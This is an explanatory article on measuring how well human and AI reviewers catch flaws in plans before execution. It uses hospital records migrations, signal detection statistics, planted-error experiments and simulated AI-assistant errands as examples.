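# How to score reviewers who look for flaws in plans that have not yet been carried out

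## Why flaws in plans are hard to score

Plan review is the search for mistakes in a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out. Hospital managers do it when they consider a new computer system, research funders do it when they read grant applications, and AI models now do some of it too. A plan describes the steps someone proposes to reach a goal. The reviewer is the person or model that judges the plan, and the executor is the person or system that later carries it out. A flaw is a feature of the plan that makes failure or harm more likely, given what the reviewer could have known at the time.

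To measure how well reviewers find flaws, researchers can show them sound and flawed plans and count their mistakes, but it is hard to determine which plans are flawed. Researchers can often check computer code by running it and answer factual questions by looking them up, but they rarely have a comparable way to check a plan.

### What a reviewer can check at once

SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on small code changes that fix bugs in open-source programs. A computer marks each attempt by running two sets of tests on the edited program, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, which shows that the edit has not broken something else. The tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of about 28% of the benchmark's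 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working code. But an engineer can read a bad test, run it and repair it.

A reviewer of a plan to move a hospital's patient records from one computer system to another can check in an afternoon whether the budget adds up, whether staff training comes before the launch date, and whether the schedule includes all the work. Seeing whether patients get their care would require carrying out the plan, which nobody can do in an afternoon. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made the first kind of check on the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which is replacing the records system in its hospitals. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (November 2026) found that the department still had no master schedule covering all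 the required work, even though it had launched the system at 13 sites that year and planned 26 more for 2027.

The same programme shows that failures can go unnoticed. When its first hospital switched over in October 2020, the new software began sending doctors' orders to a location that staff could not see. The department's inspector general, VA OIG, described this "unknown queue" in a 2022 report. According to figures from that report quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, more than 11,000 orders for clinical services went undelivered by June 2021, and the doctors received no alert. A clinical review identified 149 adverse events, two of them involving major harm.

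The inspector general found that the vendor, Oracle Cerner, had not told the department's users that the queue existed, so a reviewer working from the hospital's own documents could hardly have named it. But the reviewer could still have asked how a doctor would learn that an order had not reached its destination. If the plan didn't explain this, it had a flaw that someone could have found in advance.

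### Why the catch rate matters

Some proposals for using advanced AI safely depend on reviewers catching flaws in plans before they are carried out. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued against handing large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, to one opaque system that both plans and acts. He proposed that some models generate a range of plans, other models criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. In his follow-up article, *Role Architectures* (2023), he wrote that "choice is a human function", leaving the decision to people while AI systems supply evaluation and explanation.

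In such a design, the approval step adds delay but little protection if people and their AI critics approve most of the flawed plans. Drexler does not expect perfect review. He wants to limit the stakes of any single proposal and keep plans open to revision while the agents carry them out. That helps when people notice a flaw early and can undo the damage, but orders at the veterans' hospital kept getting lost for about eight months.

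### Delay, missing comparisons and disputed success

If researchers score the reviewers by the result of the hospital's move once it is finished, they must first decide when to measure that result. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications on such moves and found that many effects changed direction over time. At one large health system, safety reports about children's medication rose fivefold but were back to their old level three months after launch. An eye clinic needed six months to recover its former pace. At Intermountain, a US health system that researchers followed for six and a half years, emergency waiting times rose at first and recovered within a year, while visits by new patients fell and had not recovered when the study ended. A reviewer who had warned of long emergency waits would therefore be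 marked correct if researchers checked after one month, but wrong if they checked after twelve.

Waiting to see what happens does not supply a comparison either. If the reviewers persuade the hospital to reject the plan, nobody sees how it would have gone. The reviewers' decisions then determine which outcomes can be studied, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If the hospital goes ahead, there is no identical hospital that kept the old system. The Intermountain researchers approximated one by comparing four hospitals and 39 clinics that had switched with two hospitals and ten clinics that had not yet done so. Another study in the same review used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change at comparison hospitals from the change at 17 switching hospitals over the same period. It found no link between the switch and deaths or readmissions within 30 days.

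These are good ways to learn whether changing systems harms patients on average, but they help much less with scoring a reviewer. Testing the objection that "this plan has no alarm for lost orders" would require the same hospital to follow the same plan with the alarm added. The average effect across many hospitals can also stay unclear for years. A 2024 review, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, counted 32 studies of one broad type of electronic record, of which nine found a significant fall in deaths, two found a rise, and 21 found no significant effect.

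Acting on a good objection can remove the evidence that it was right. If the planners add an alarm because a reviewer warned that orders could go missing, and none do, the result looks the same as it would have if the warning had been needless.

Whether a move succeeded also depends on what the hospital was trying to achieve. *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, a commentary on these moves, cites research in which neither death rates nor hospitals' bond ratings got worse. It also cites evidence that doctors had to switch between tasks more often, and it describes many adverse events almost certainly related to the change, such as doses set at the wrong level. From the same facts, a finance director could call the move a success and a ward doctor could call it a failure. In the veterans' programme, officials told the GAO that four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance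 targets, and took this to mean that the sites could serve veterans about as well as before. The survey of staff who use the system was not yet complete. Meanwhile, Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*, reported anger over the programme from both parties in Congress.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber treated this kind of dispute as a basic feature of public planning. They called such planning problems "wicked" and argued that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good or objective definition of equity to judge a policy against. A records system is less contentious than the social policies they had in mind, since everyone agrees that orders should reach the pharmacy. But people still have to decide how many extra hours of staff time a safer prescription is worth, and they can't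 settle that by collecting more data.

### Verdicts, named flaws and forecasts

Studies of plan review also differ in the reviewer's task. The reviewer may give a verdict (reject this plan), name a specific flaw (nothing alerts a doctor to a lost order), or make a forecast (a 30% chance that emergency waits will still be longer after a year). Someone can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

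A reviewer who rejects the hospital's plan because the budget looks thin has reached the right verdict but missed the lost orders. If the planners then raise the budget, orders can still be lost. In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-annotated right and wrong solutions to hard problems, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complained that research on overseeing AI had mostly tested whether judges reach the correct yes-or-no decision, and far less often whether they identify the real problem when they reject something.

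When the task is easy, reviewers who reject a bad plan can usually identify the actual flaw. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the evidence. When they rejected a bad recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98% of the time. A reviewer of a hospital plan that runs to hundreds of pages has many more ways to reject it for the wrong reason.

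A reviewer can forecast a plan's results without reading it. Miake-Lye and colleagues found four studies that timed staff before and after a change of system, and all four reported an immediate loss of productivity. A reviewer who knows this can predict the same loss at the next hospital that changes systems without having found a flaw in the hospital's plan, and the prediction will probably be right.

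### Sound plans that fail

Even with a perfect record of results, researchers could not tell which plans were flawed. A flaw raises the chance of failure but does not guarantee it, and a plan without flaws can still fail through bad luck.

| | The move goes well | The move goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan** | The alarm for lost orders works, and staff resend them within the hour. | A flood nobody could have foreseen closes the data centre in launch week. |
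| **Flawed plan** | There is no alarm, but a pharmacist happens to notice the first lost orders. | There is no alarm, and orders go missing for months. |

A study that scores reviewers by results alone gets the top right and bottom left cells wrong. Human judges who know the result make similar mistakes. They tend to think worse of a decision that turned out badly (outcome bias) and to overestimate how foreseeable the result was (hindsight bias).

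### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose for now that researchers know which plans are flawed. They give two reviewers 100 plans, 50 flawed and 50 sound. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of flawed plans they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound plans they flag.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans flagged | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Sound plans flagged | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
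| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Researchers usually want to measure discrimination, meaning how well a reviewer tells flawed plans from sound ones, apart from a general readiness to object. The strict reviewer catches more flaws, but that alone doesn't show better discrimination, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch all 50 and be useless.

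Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a way to separate the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea. Each case produces some amount of an inner quantity, which for a plan reviewer one might call suspicion. Flawed plans produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain level, the decision threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations:

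d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. For the strict reviewer, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is −0.52, and subtracting the unrounded values gives 1.81. For the lenient reviewer, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives the same difference. The two reviewers distinguish flawed plans from sound ones equally well, but the strict one objects at a lower level of suspicion. A score of 0 means no ability to distinguish the plans, and a reviewer who objects to everything would get that score.

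The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve in both groups, with the same spread. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no verdicts; they need graded ratings. Small studies can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total for each group, before calculating the rates.

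Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, depends on both discrimination and the threshold. Both reviewers in the table are right 80 times out of 100. If only ten of the 100 plans were flawed, and the reviewers caught flaws and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, the strict one would be right 72 times and the lenient one 88 times, although neither had become better or worse at seeing flaws. When Chen and colleagues attached a detailed account of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly made, the reviewing models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models still caught nearly every error, and their discrimination (d′) did not fall, but false alarms rose from 39% to 60%.

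Which threshold is best depends on the setting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives the standard rule. A reviewer should object when the signs of trouble are more likely to come from a flawed plan than from a sound one by at least this factor:

(share of sound plans ÷ share of flawed plans) × (stakes of judging a sound plan correctly ÷ stakes of judging a flawed plan correctly)

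The stakes are the value of a correct verdict plus the harm from a wrong one. If one plan in ten is flawed and the stakes are equal for flawed and sound plans, the factor is nine, so the reviewer should object only when the signs of a flaw are strong. If flawed plans carry nine times the stakes, because patients may be hurt, the factor drops to one and weaker signs justify an objection. A strict reviewer may therefore suit a hospital but raise more objections than a funding agency can handle.

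### What stands in for the truth

All of these calculations depended on knowing which 50 plans were flawed. In medicine, researchers who evaluate a diagnostic test get the equivalent information from a reference standard. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a set of guidelines for reporting such studies, define the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. They reserve "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. They also warn that estimates of a test's accuracy can differ because studies define the reference standard differently. In studies of plan review, the reference standard is whatever the researchers treat as the truth when they mark a reviewer right or wrong, whether or not a better method was available.

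If researchers use failure as the reference standard for flaws, even a perfect reviewer can appear to make mistakes. Suppose that 40% of flawed plans fail and 10% of sound ones do. Of the 100 plans above, 20 flawed and five sound ones will fail. A reviewer who flags all 50 flawed plans and nothing else will have flagged 20 of the 25 failures, for a hit rate of 80%, and 30 of the 75 successes, for a false alarm rate of 40%. Her d′ will be about 1.1.

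Researchers have tried many substitutes for knowing a plan's actual flaws. Some plant an error in the plan so they know it contains one. Some have a simulated executor or paid people carry out the steps. Others collect errors that staff discovered later during normal work, or ask a panel of experts. Some use a proxy outcome, an early or easily measured result in place of the one that matters, and others have reviewers look back at finished cases. Where no result is available, researchers have scored forecasters by how closely they agree with one another.

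## Errors planted in an AI system's writing plans

Researchers can be sure that a plan contains a flaw if they put it there themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar, Lindley and Poelitz (January 2026) planted flaws in plans that an AI model had written for ordinary office tasks. Some AI tools now show users a list of steps along with the finished text, and the researchers wanted to know whether a short exercise would make people read those steps more critically.

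### Five tasks, three planted errors

The researchers recruited 214 people online in the UK and the US, paid them £12.50 an hour and offered a bonus for good feedback. For each of five tasks, participants read some source material, clicked a button, and received a plan followed by a draft. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. For three of the tasks, they had told the model what type of error to include.

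| Task | Steps in plan | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Library notice | 4 | None |
| Report on an app's user reviews | 6 | Incorrect step: emphasise the positives, although many reviews are complaints |
| Persuasive essay on importing medicines | 6 | None |
| Summary of a council meeting | 6 | Missing step: nothing covers follow-up actions |
| Summary of a news article | 6 | Irrelevant steps: sort the article into themes and stress its symbolism, although the client wants only the new findings |

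After a first look, participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. The 45 people in the assumptions group then chose at least one step and answered a multiple-choice question about what the AI had assumed in proposing it. The 50 in the "what if" group picked the plan's most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 did both exercises, and 60 did neither and clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback.

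### From written feedback to a score

The researchers compared the feedback with their list of planted errors. A response counted as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it found no problem in a plan without one. Accepting a plan with a planted error counted as overreliance, so the overreliance rate is roughly one minus the hit rate. Rejecting a plan without one counted as underreliance, so the underreliance rate is the false alarm rate.

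The match is only rough because someone can reject a flawed plan for the wrong reason. A participant might reject the meeting summary for being too long without noticing the missing step. The paper defines overreliance in one place as accepting the flawed output and in another as failing to detect the error, so that participant overrelied only under the second definition.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests AI judges on research claims with planted faults, reports correct verdicts and identified faults separately. The two scores can rank reviewers differently. The paper compares a judge that had a calculator with one that didn't, on cases that both completed. The judge with the calculator identified more planted faults, 318 against 307, but gave fewer correct verdicts, 383 against 415.

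### What the exercises changed

The assumptions group overrelied on flawed plans least often and the "what if" group most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (chi-squared 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for two groups of nearly equal size means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The assumptions group was also more accurate overall than the "what if" group (chi-squared 7.20, p = 0.04, V = 0.12).

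Neither group's accuracy, overreliance or underreliance differed reliably from that of the people who only clicked "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but these tests show only that it did better than the other exercise, not that it did better than no exercise. More people in the assumptions group than in the "Proceed" group changed their readiness rating, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for personal differences and repeated answers.

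The difference between the two exercises is also open to doubt. The reported V matches a calculation that treats 285 judgments, three from each of 95 people, as independent. Someone who overlooks one error is probably more likely to overlook the next, so the p-value is probably too small. Dropouts may also have affected the result. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation and attribute the unequal final sizes to people leaving. Since one group finished with 60 members, the assumptions group must have lost at least 14, or nearly a quarter. If the least attentive people left, that alone would make the rest look better.

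The assumptions questions also gave hints. In the meeting task, where the plan omitted follow-up actions, one of the answers offered for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Anyone who opened that question read almost exactly what the plan had left out. The "what if" questions used the same general wording for every task and gave no such hints. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the hints. Researchers could avoid this by wording the assumptions questions just as generally.

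### A ranking that turns upside down

The paper also reports a statistical model that seems to contradict the raw results. The model adjusts for the task, each person's general level, and their survey answers about thinking style and AI use. It estimates that the assumptions group had less than half the odds of an accurate response that the "Proceed" group had (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

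| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model's coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both exercises | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| "Proceed" only | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4 | 58% | 42% |

Adjustment can change a ranking when groups differ in relevant ways, but these groups did not differ significantly in thinking style, AI use or trust in AI, so it would be surprising if adjustment reversed the whole order. The task ranking is also reversed. Raw accuracy was lower on the three tasks with planted errors, but the model's accuracy estimates for them were higher. Every participant did all five tasks, so differences between people can't explain this.

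The most likely explanation is that the researchers fitted the model with 1 standing for a wrong response. This matches the appendix, which says that the assumptions exercise made people less likely to judge *incorrectly* whether an error was present. The odds ratio of 0.45 would then describe the odds of being wrong, and the assumptions group's odds of being right would be about 2.2 times those of the "Proceed" group. Another possibility is that the researchers used the formula in the appendix, which assigns a 1 only when someone correctly identified an error. That would lower scores on the error-free tasks, where there is nothing to identify, but the assumptions group would still come first because it missed the fewest errors.

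Reversing the coding does not settle whether the assumptions exercise beats no exercise. The model's main estimate for that comparison has a p-value of 0.002, but a follow-up test in the same appendix gives 0.33 for the same two groups. Correcting 0.002 for comparisons among four groups should give about 0.01. At least one of the two reported p-values must be wrong, and finding out which would require the original data.

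### Errors that researchers can think of

Researchers who plant a flaw in a plan know where it is as soon as they have made the edit, and they can give every reviewer the same flaw. Journals and hospitals have used the method for the same reasons. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of clinical trials. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which doctors reviewing treatment plans at group meetings missed 45% of simulated errors.

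These figures describe the planted errors, and reviewers may find natural ones harder or easier. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, as *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) recounts. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones remained:

estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

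If testers find eight of ten planted errors and 20 real ones, they can estimate that there are 25 real errors, five of them still hidden. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In practice, the method succeeded for errors that were easy to find but failed for difficult ones.

Automated checks can also miss errors their designers did not expect. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, examined a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. Its designers built checks for the failures they foresaw, such as queries to tables that don't exist and figures that no query returned. A valid query that answers the wrong question can pass such checks. On 1,534 benchmark questions, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one only about 62%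 of the time (chance would give 50%), and the system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers.

The three errors in the writing plans were probably fairly easy to find, because a careful reader could catch each one by comparing the plan with the instructions and source material on the same screen. The lost orders at the veterans' hospital were a different kind of flaw, because the planners' documents did not mention the queue where the orders disappeared.

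Researchers could make planted errors more realistic by taking them from plans that failed and inserting them into similar plans that worked. Records of errors found during real radiotherapy work are one possible source. Medical physicists, who check treatment plans before patients receive radiation, already choose practice errors systematically. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, offers mock plans with errors based on a formal risk assessment. Taking errors from failed plans would still leave out failures that nobody noticed or traced back to the plan.

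### Real flaws that nobody planted

The essay on importing medicines counts as a clean plan, but a reviewer could reasonably object to it. According to the fact sheet given to participants, Canada fears shortages if Americans import many more of its drugs. The plan has a step for answering safety concerns but none for answering this one, and the draft then blames opposition mostly on lobbying. A participant who rejected the plan for ignoring the shortages would be scored as wrong and underreliant.

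The same thing can happen with a flawed plan. The draft about the council meeting describes the vote as unanimous, but the minutes record only that the motion carried. A participant who reported only this invented detail would score zero, because the planted error was the missing follow-up actions.

An independent audit of the supposedly clean plans would reduce this problem, especially if the auditors did not know which plans the researchers had edited. The auditors could also judge each objection that reviewers raise. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, judged objections this way for AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and gave the systems both the edited and unedited copies. They then used AI judges and automatic calculations to sort the objections to the unedited copies into confirmed issues,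 false positives and ambiguous cases. One system raised 106 objections to the 15 unedited astrophysics papers, and the audit found only about three of them clearly false. Counting all 106 as false alarms would have badly misrepresented that system. However, they did not have people check the false-positive rulings, and AI judges may make the same mistakes as AI reviewers.

A simpler remedy is to count false alarms only for the kind of error that the researchers planted. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to check 20 automated radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer, five of which contained a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both. The physicists' other concerns, such as the handling of a hip implant, did not count against them. Three of the physicists caught all four margin errors,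 so they would have received perfect scores if the study had used only flawed plans. But they also objected to the margins in 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans where the margins were correct.

### Whether the error would have mattered

The scoring gives all three errors in the writing plans equal weight. A product team that hears only praise may leave a broken feature in place, while a museum loses very little if its news summary has an extra sentence about symbolism. Nobody used the drafts, so the experiment provides no evidence about these consequences.

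Researchers could give each flaw a severity weight and calculate a weighted hit rate:

weighted hit rate = total weight of the flaws caught ÷ total weight of all flaws

Suppose the one-sided report has a weight of 5, the missing actions 3 and the irrelevant steps 1. A reviewer who catches only the first error scores 5 out of 9, or 56%. A reviewer who catches only the other two scores 44%, although she found twice as many errors. Because the result depends on the weights, researchers should set them before they see any reviews, preferably with help from people the result would affect.

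In some fields, researchers can calculate the harm an error would cause. Court and colleagues calculated how the wrong margins would change the radiation dose. The minimum dose reaching 98% of the correctly drawn prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but these grades partly describe how obvious an error is rather than how much damage it does. For everyday plans, researchers could carry out the plan with and without the error in a simulated service and compare the results without affecting anyone.

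### Reading the plan after the work is done

Participants saw the draft before they gave their final verdict, so the study only partly tested review before execution. A person could notice that the finished report ignored the app's complaints and only then find the step responsible. In separate interviews with 12 people using the same materials, five concentrated on the draft first, four started with the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. The draft may have made errors easier to find by showing their effects, or harder by presenting them in fluent prose. Researchers could measure its influence by showing some participants the plan alone and recording their verdicts before revealing the draft.

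The payment and the bonus probably also encouraged reviewers to read more carefully than people usually read plans. *Waypoint* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI agents to write software. Six of them described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through, and one would read at most a page before accepting.

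## Everyday AI plans run in a simulated service

Researchers can carry out a plan in a simulation to see whether a flaw spoils the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did this with an AI assistant for everyday errands. The researchers also rated the plans, so the same reviewers can be scored either by the quality of the plan or by how the run turned out.

### Six errands, four groups

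The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model far weaker than the models of 2026. Its errands were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each errand, it wrote a plan with numbered main steps and more detailed sub-steps. It then turned each main step into a single action, such as a card payment, and sent that action to a simulated service that the researchers had programmed.

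The analysis covers 248 people from an online recruitment site, in four groups:

| | Assistant acts alone | Participant can correct each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan stays as written** | 63 people | 64 people |
| **Participant can edit the plan** | 61 people | 60 people |

All participants answered yes or no when asked if they trusted the execution of each plan to "provide a correct outcome". The fully automatic group of 63 is the most useful for scoring reviewers because its members all judged the same six plans and could not change the plans or the runs.

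### Two ways to mark the same answer

He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5:

1. The plan does not cover what the user asked for.
2. It covers the request but breaks the format, for instance by putting two actions into one main step.
3. At least one step does not match the action that the errand needs.
4. Details that an action needs are missing or wrong.
5. The plan covers the whole request and gives every necessary detail.

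They then compared each participant's answer with the rating, in a measure they call calibrated trust in the plan:

calibrated trust = 1 if the participant trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

The average over participants is the share of verdicts that were correct according to the rating. The researchers separately measured execution accuracy, the share of runs that ended with the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, did not count against a run.

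Execution accuracy can also serve as a reference standard. A participant is then right to trust a plan if the run succeeds and right to distrust it if the run fails. He and colleagues did not report this score for trust in the plan, but their averages allow an estimate:

score by run = (share who trusted × share of runs that succeeded) + (share who distrusted × share of runs that failed)

For the card payment, this gives 0.79 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.22 = 0.66. The table shows the results for the fully automatic group. We calculated the last column ourselves.

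| Errand | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded | Score by rating | Score by run (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2. Card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 3. Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4. Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 5. Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
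| Average | | 87% | 54% | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Participants did badly on the card payment and well on the trip to Japan when judged by the rating. Judging the same answers by the run reverses that order.

The estimate assumes that a participant's trust in a plan was independent of how the run turned out. This is reasonable, since everyone saw the same plan and nobody could influence the run. Even if the assumption were wrong, the reversal would hold, because the card payment would score at least 0.57 and the Japan trip at most 0.25 no matter which participants' trust coincided with successful runs. He and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could replace the estimates with exact counts.

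The two averages are almost the same, and neither is impressive, because someone who trusted every plan would score 0.50 by the rating and 0.54 by the run. By our calculation, participants distrusted 14% of the plans rated below 5 and 13% of the plans rated 5, which gives a d′ of less than 0.1. The figures are again 14% for plans that failed when run and 13% for plans that succeeded. The choice of standard changes which errands people seem to judge well, but under both standards participants could hardly tell good plans from bad ones.

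### When the executor is at fault

The plan for the trip to Japan included the dates and all the sights the user wanted to see. It told the assistant to show the user the possible itineraries and ask for a choice. Acting alone, the assistant usually chose the first route and booked hotels along it, although the second route fitted the request. This was the assistant's mistake, and a reviewer could not have found it by reading the plan, because the plan did not name a route. Scoring reviewers by the outcome of the run still marks nearly everyone who trusted the plan as wrong.

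The card payment plan, by contrast, had a flaw but usually succeeded when run. The user had given only the last five digits of the credit card, and the plan had no step for finding the full number. According to the paper's appendix, the assistant could not complete the errand without the full number, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figure of 78% successful runs. The assistant may have looked up the number without being told to, making up for the flaw in the plan. Or the simulated bank may have accepted the five digits, which would mean the test was too lenient. Either way, a participant who noticed the missing step had found a real gap, and scoring by the run would usually mark her wrong.

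Whether something is a flaw can also depend on who carries out the plan. The currency plan combined buying euros and selling dollars in one main step. Because this assistant took only one action per main step, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars, and every run failed. A more flexible assistant might have done both. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule to participants, but only 11% of the automatic group distrusted the plan. After watching the run, 48% distrusted the result.

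Across all four groups, better plans succeeded more often:

| Plan rating | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 66.7% |

This does not show that the rating predicts success well in general. Plans for the currency errand probably make up most of the lowest group, so the 1.8% largely reflects one formatting rule. The top group includes both the alarms, which nearly always worked, and the trip to Japan, which nearly always failed. He and colleagues examined 235 failed runs of plans rated 5 and found that the assistant had filled in a wrong detail in 48.9% of them and had failed to produce a valid action in another 48.5%.

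Newer models also fail with good plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave three small models plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans came from steps that experts had marked as essential, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand. GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. If reviewers were scored on whether the run succeeded, a reviewer who approved all of these plans would be marked wrong on 64% to 83% of them, depending on which model carried them out.

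A failed run can also have more than one cause. *ASPERA* (2025), a simulated environment for AI assistants, distinguishes programs that crash from programs that run but do not do what the user wanted. Programs often still gave the wrong result after their crashes were repaired by hand, so a crash can hide a flaw in the plan.

### Edits that made good plans worse

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits helped a little with the currency errand, where the average rating rose from 2.0 to about 2.35 and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But they lowered the average rating of all three plans that had started at 5.

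Part of that decline is built into the scale, since a plan rated 5 can only stay the same or get worse. But the runs show that some of the damage was real. Among people who left the execution to the assistant, the alarm plan succeeded 75% of the time for those who could edit it and 95% for those who could not. When He and colleagues left out the plans whose rating had fallen, the success rate with editing was 94%. They had also excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans each, so editing may have done slightly more damage in the full sample.

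A reviewer's edits provide information that a yes-or-no verdict cannot. Two reviewers may both wrongly object to the alarm plan, but one may reword a step harmlessly while the other deletes the step that sets the Thursday alarm. Researchers could run each edited plan to see whether the edit broke it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants revised plans that could contain errors, and the researchers scored both plan completeness and task success.

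### Plans that a computer can check

For some artificial problems, a computer can check whether a plan is correct without an expert's rating. Researchers write down the starting situation, the goal and the rules for each action in a formal language, often the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which are true afterwards. The computer goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. The plan is correct if no action breaks a rule and the goal is true at the end.

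*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. In one example, the robot carries ball 3 to room 2 in its left gripper, picks up ball 4 with its right gripper and puts ball 3 down. It then goes to room 3 and picks up ball 2 with its left gripper. If the plan left out putting ball 3 down, the checker would reject the step of picking up ball 2, because the left gripper would still be full.

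Thirty participants judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional planning program, whose plans were always correct. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, and each produced one correct plan and one incorrect plan.

| Planner | When participants accepted or rejected the plan | Average correct verdicts out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.76 |
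| GPT-4o | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | After reading whether it was correct, and why | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with revision | After the model had rewritten part of it | 1.38 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's accuracy, and the difference between 1.52 and 1.76 was statistically significant (p = 0.020). But the explanations revealed the answer, so this comparison measures whether people accept a correction rather than whether they can find a flaw. The conventional program's score doesn't measure flaw detection either, because the program never produced a flawed plan and anyone who accepted everything would have scored 2.

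The plain GPT-4o condition is the fairest test of reviewing. Participants were right 76% of the time, and they would have been right 50% of the time by accepting everything. They may have done better than the people judging errands because they could trace every ball on the page and did not have to guess how an assistant would interpret a step.

Participants also rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7. Before learning whether the plans were correct, they gave the conventional program an average of 5.68 and plain GPT-4o 3.97. Afterwards, the program's average rose to 6.27 and plain GPT-4o's hardly changed. With revision, final trust in GPT-4o was higher (4.45, compared with 3.85 without it), but accuracy was slightly lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they are a reason to measure trust and accuracy separately.

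Formal checking makes it easy to mark large numbers of plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) used a validation program to check solutions to newly created planning problems. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional planner solved 234.

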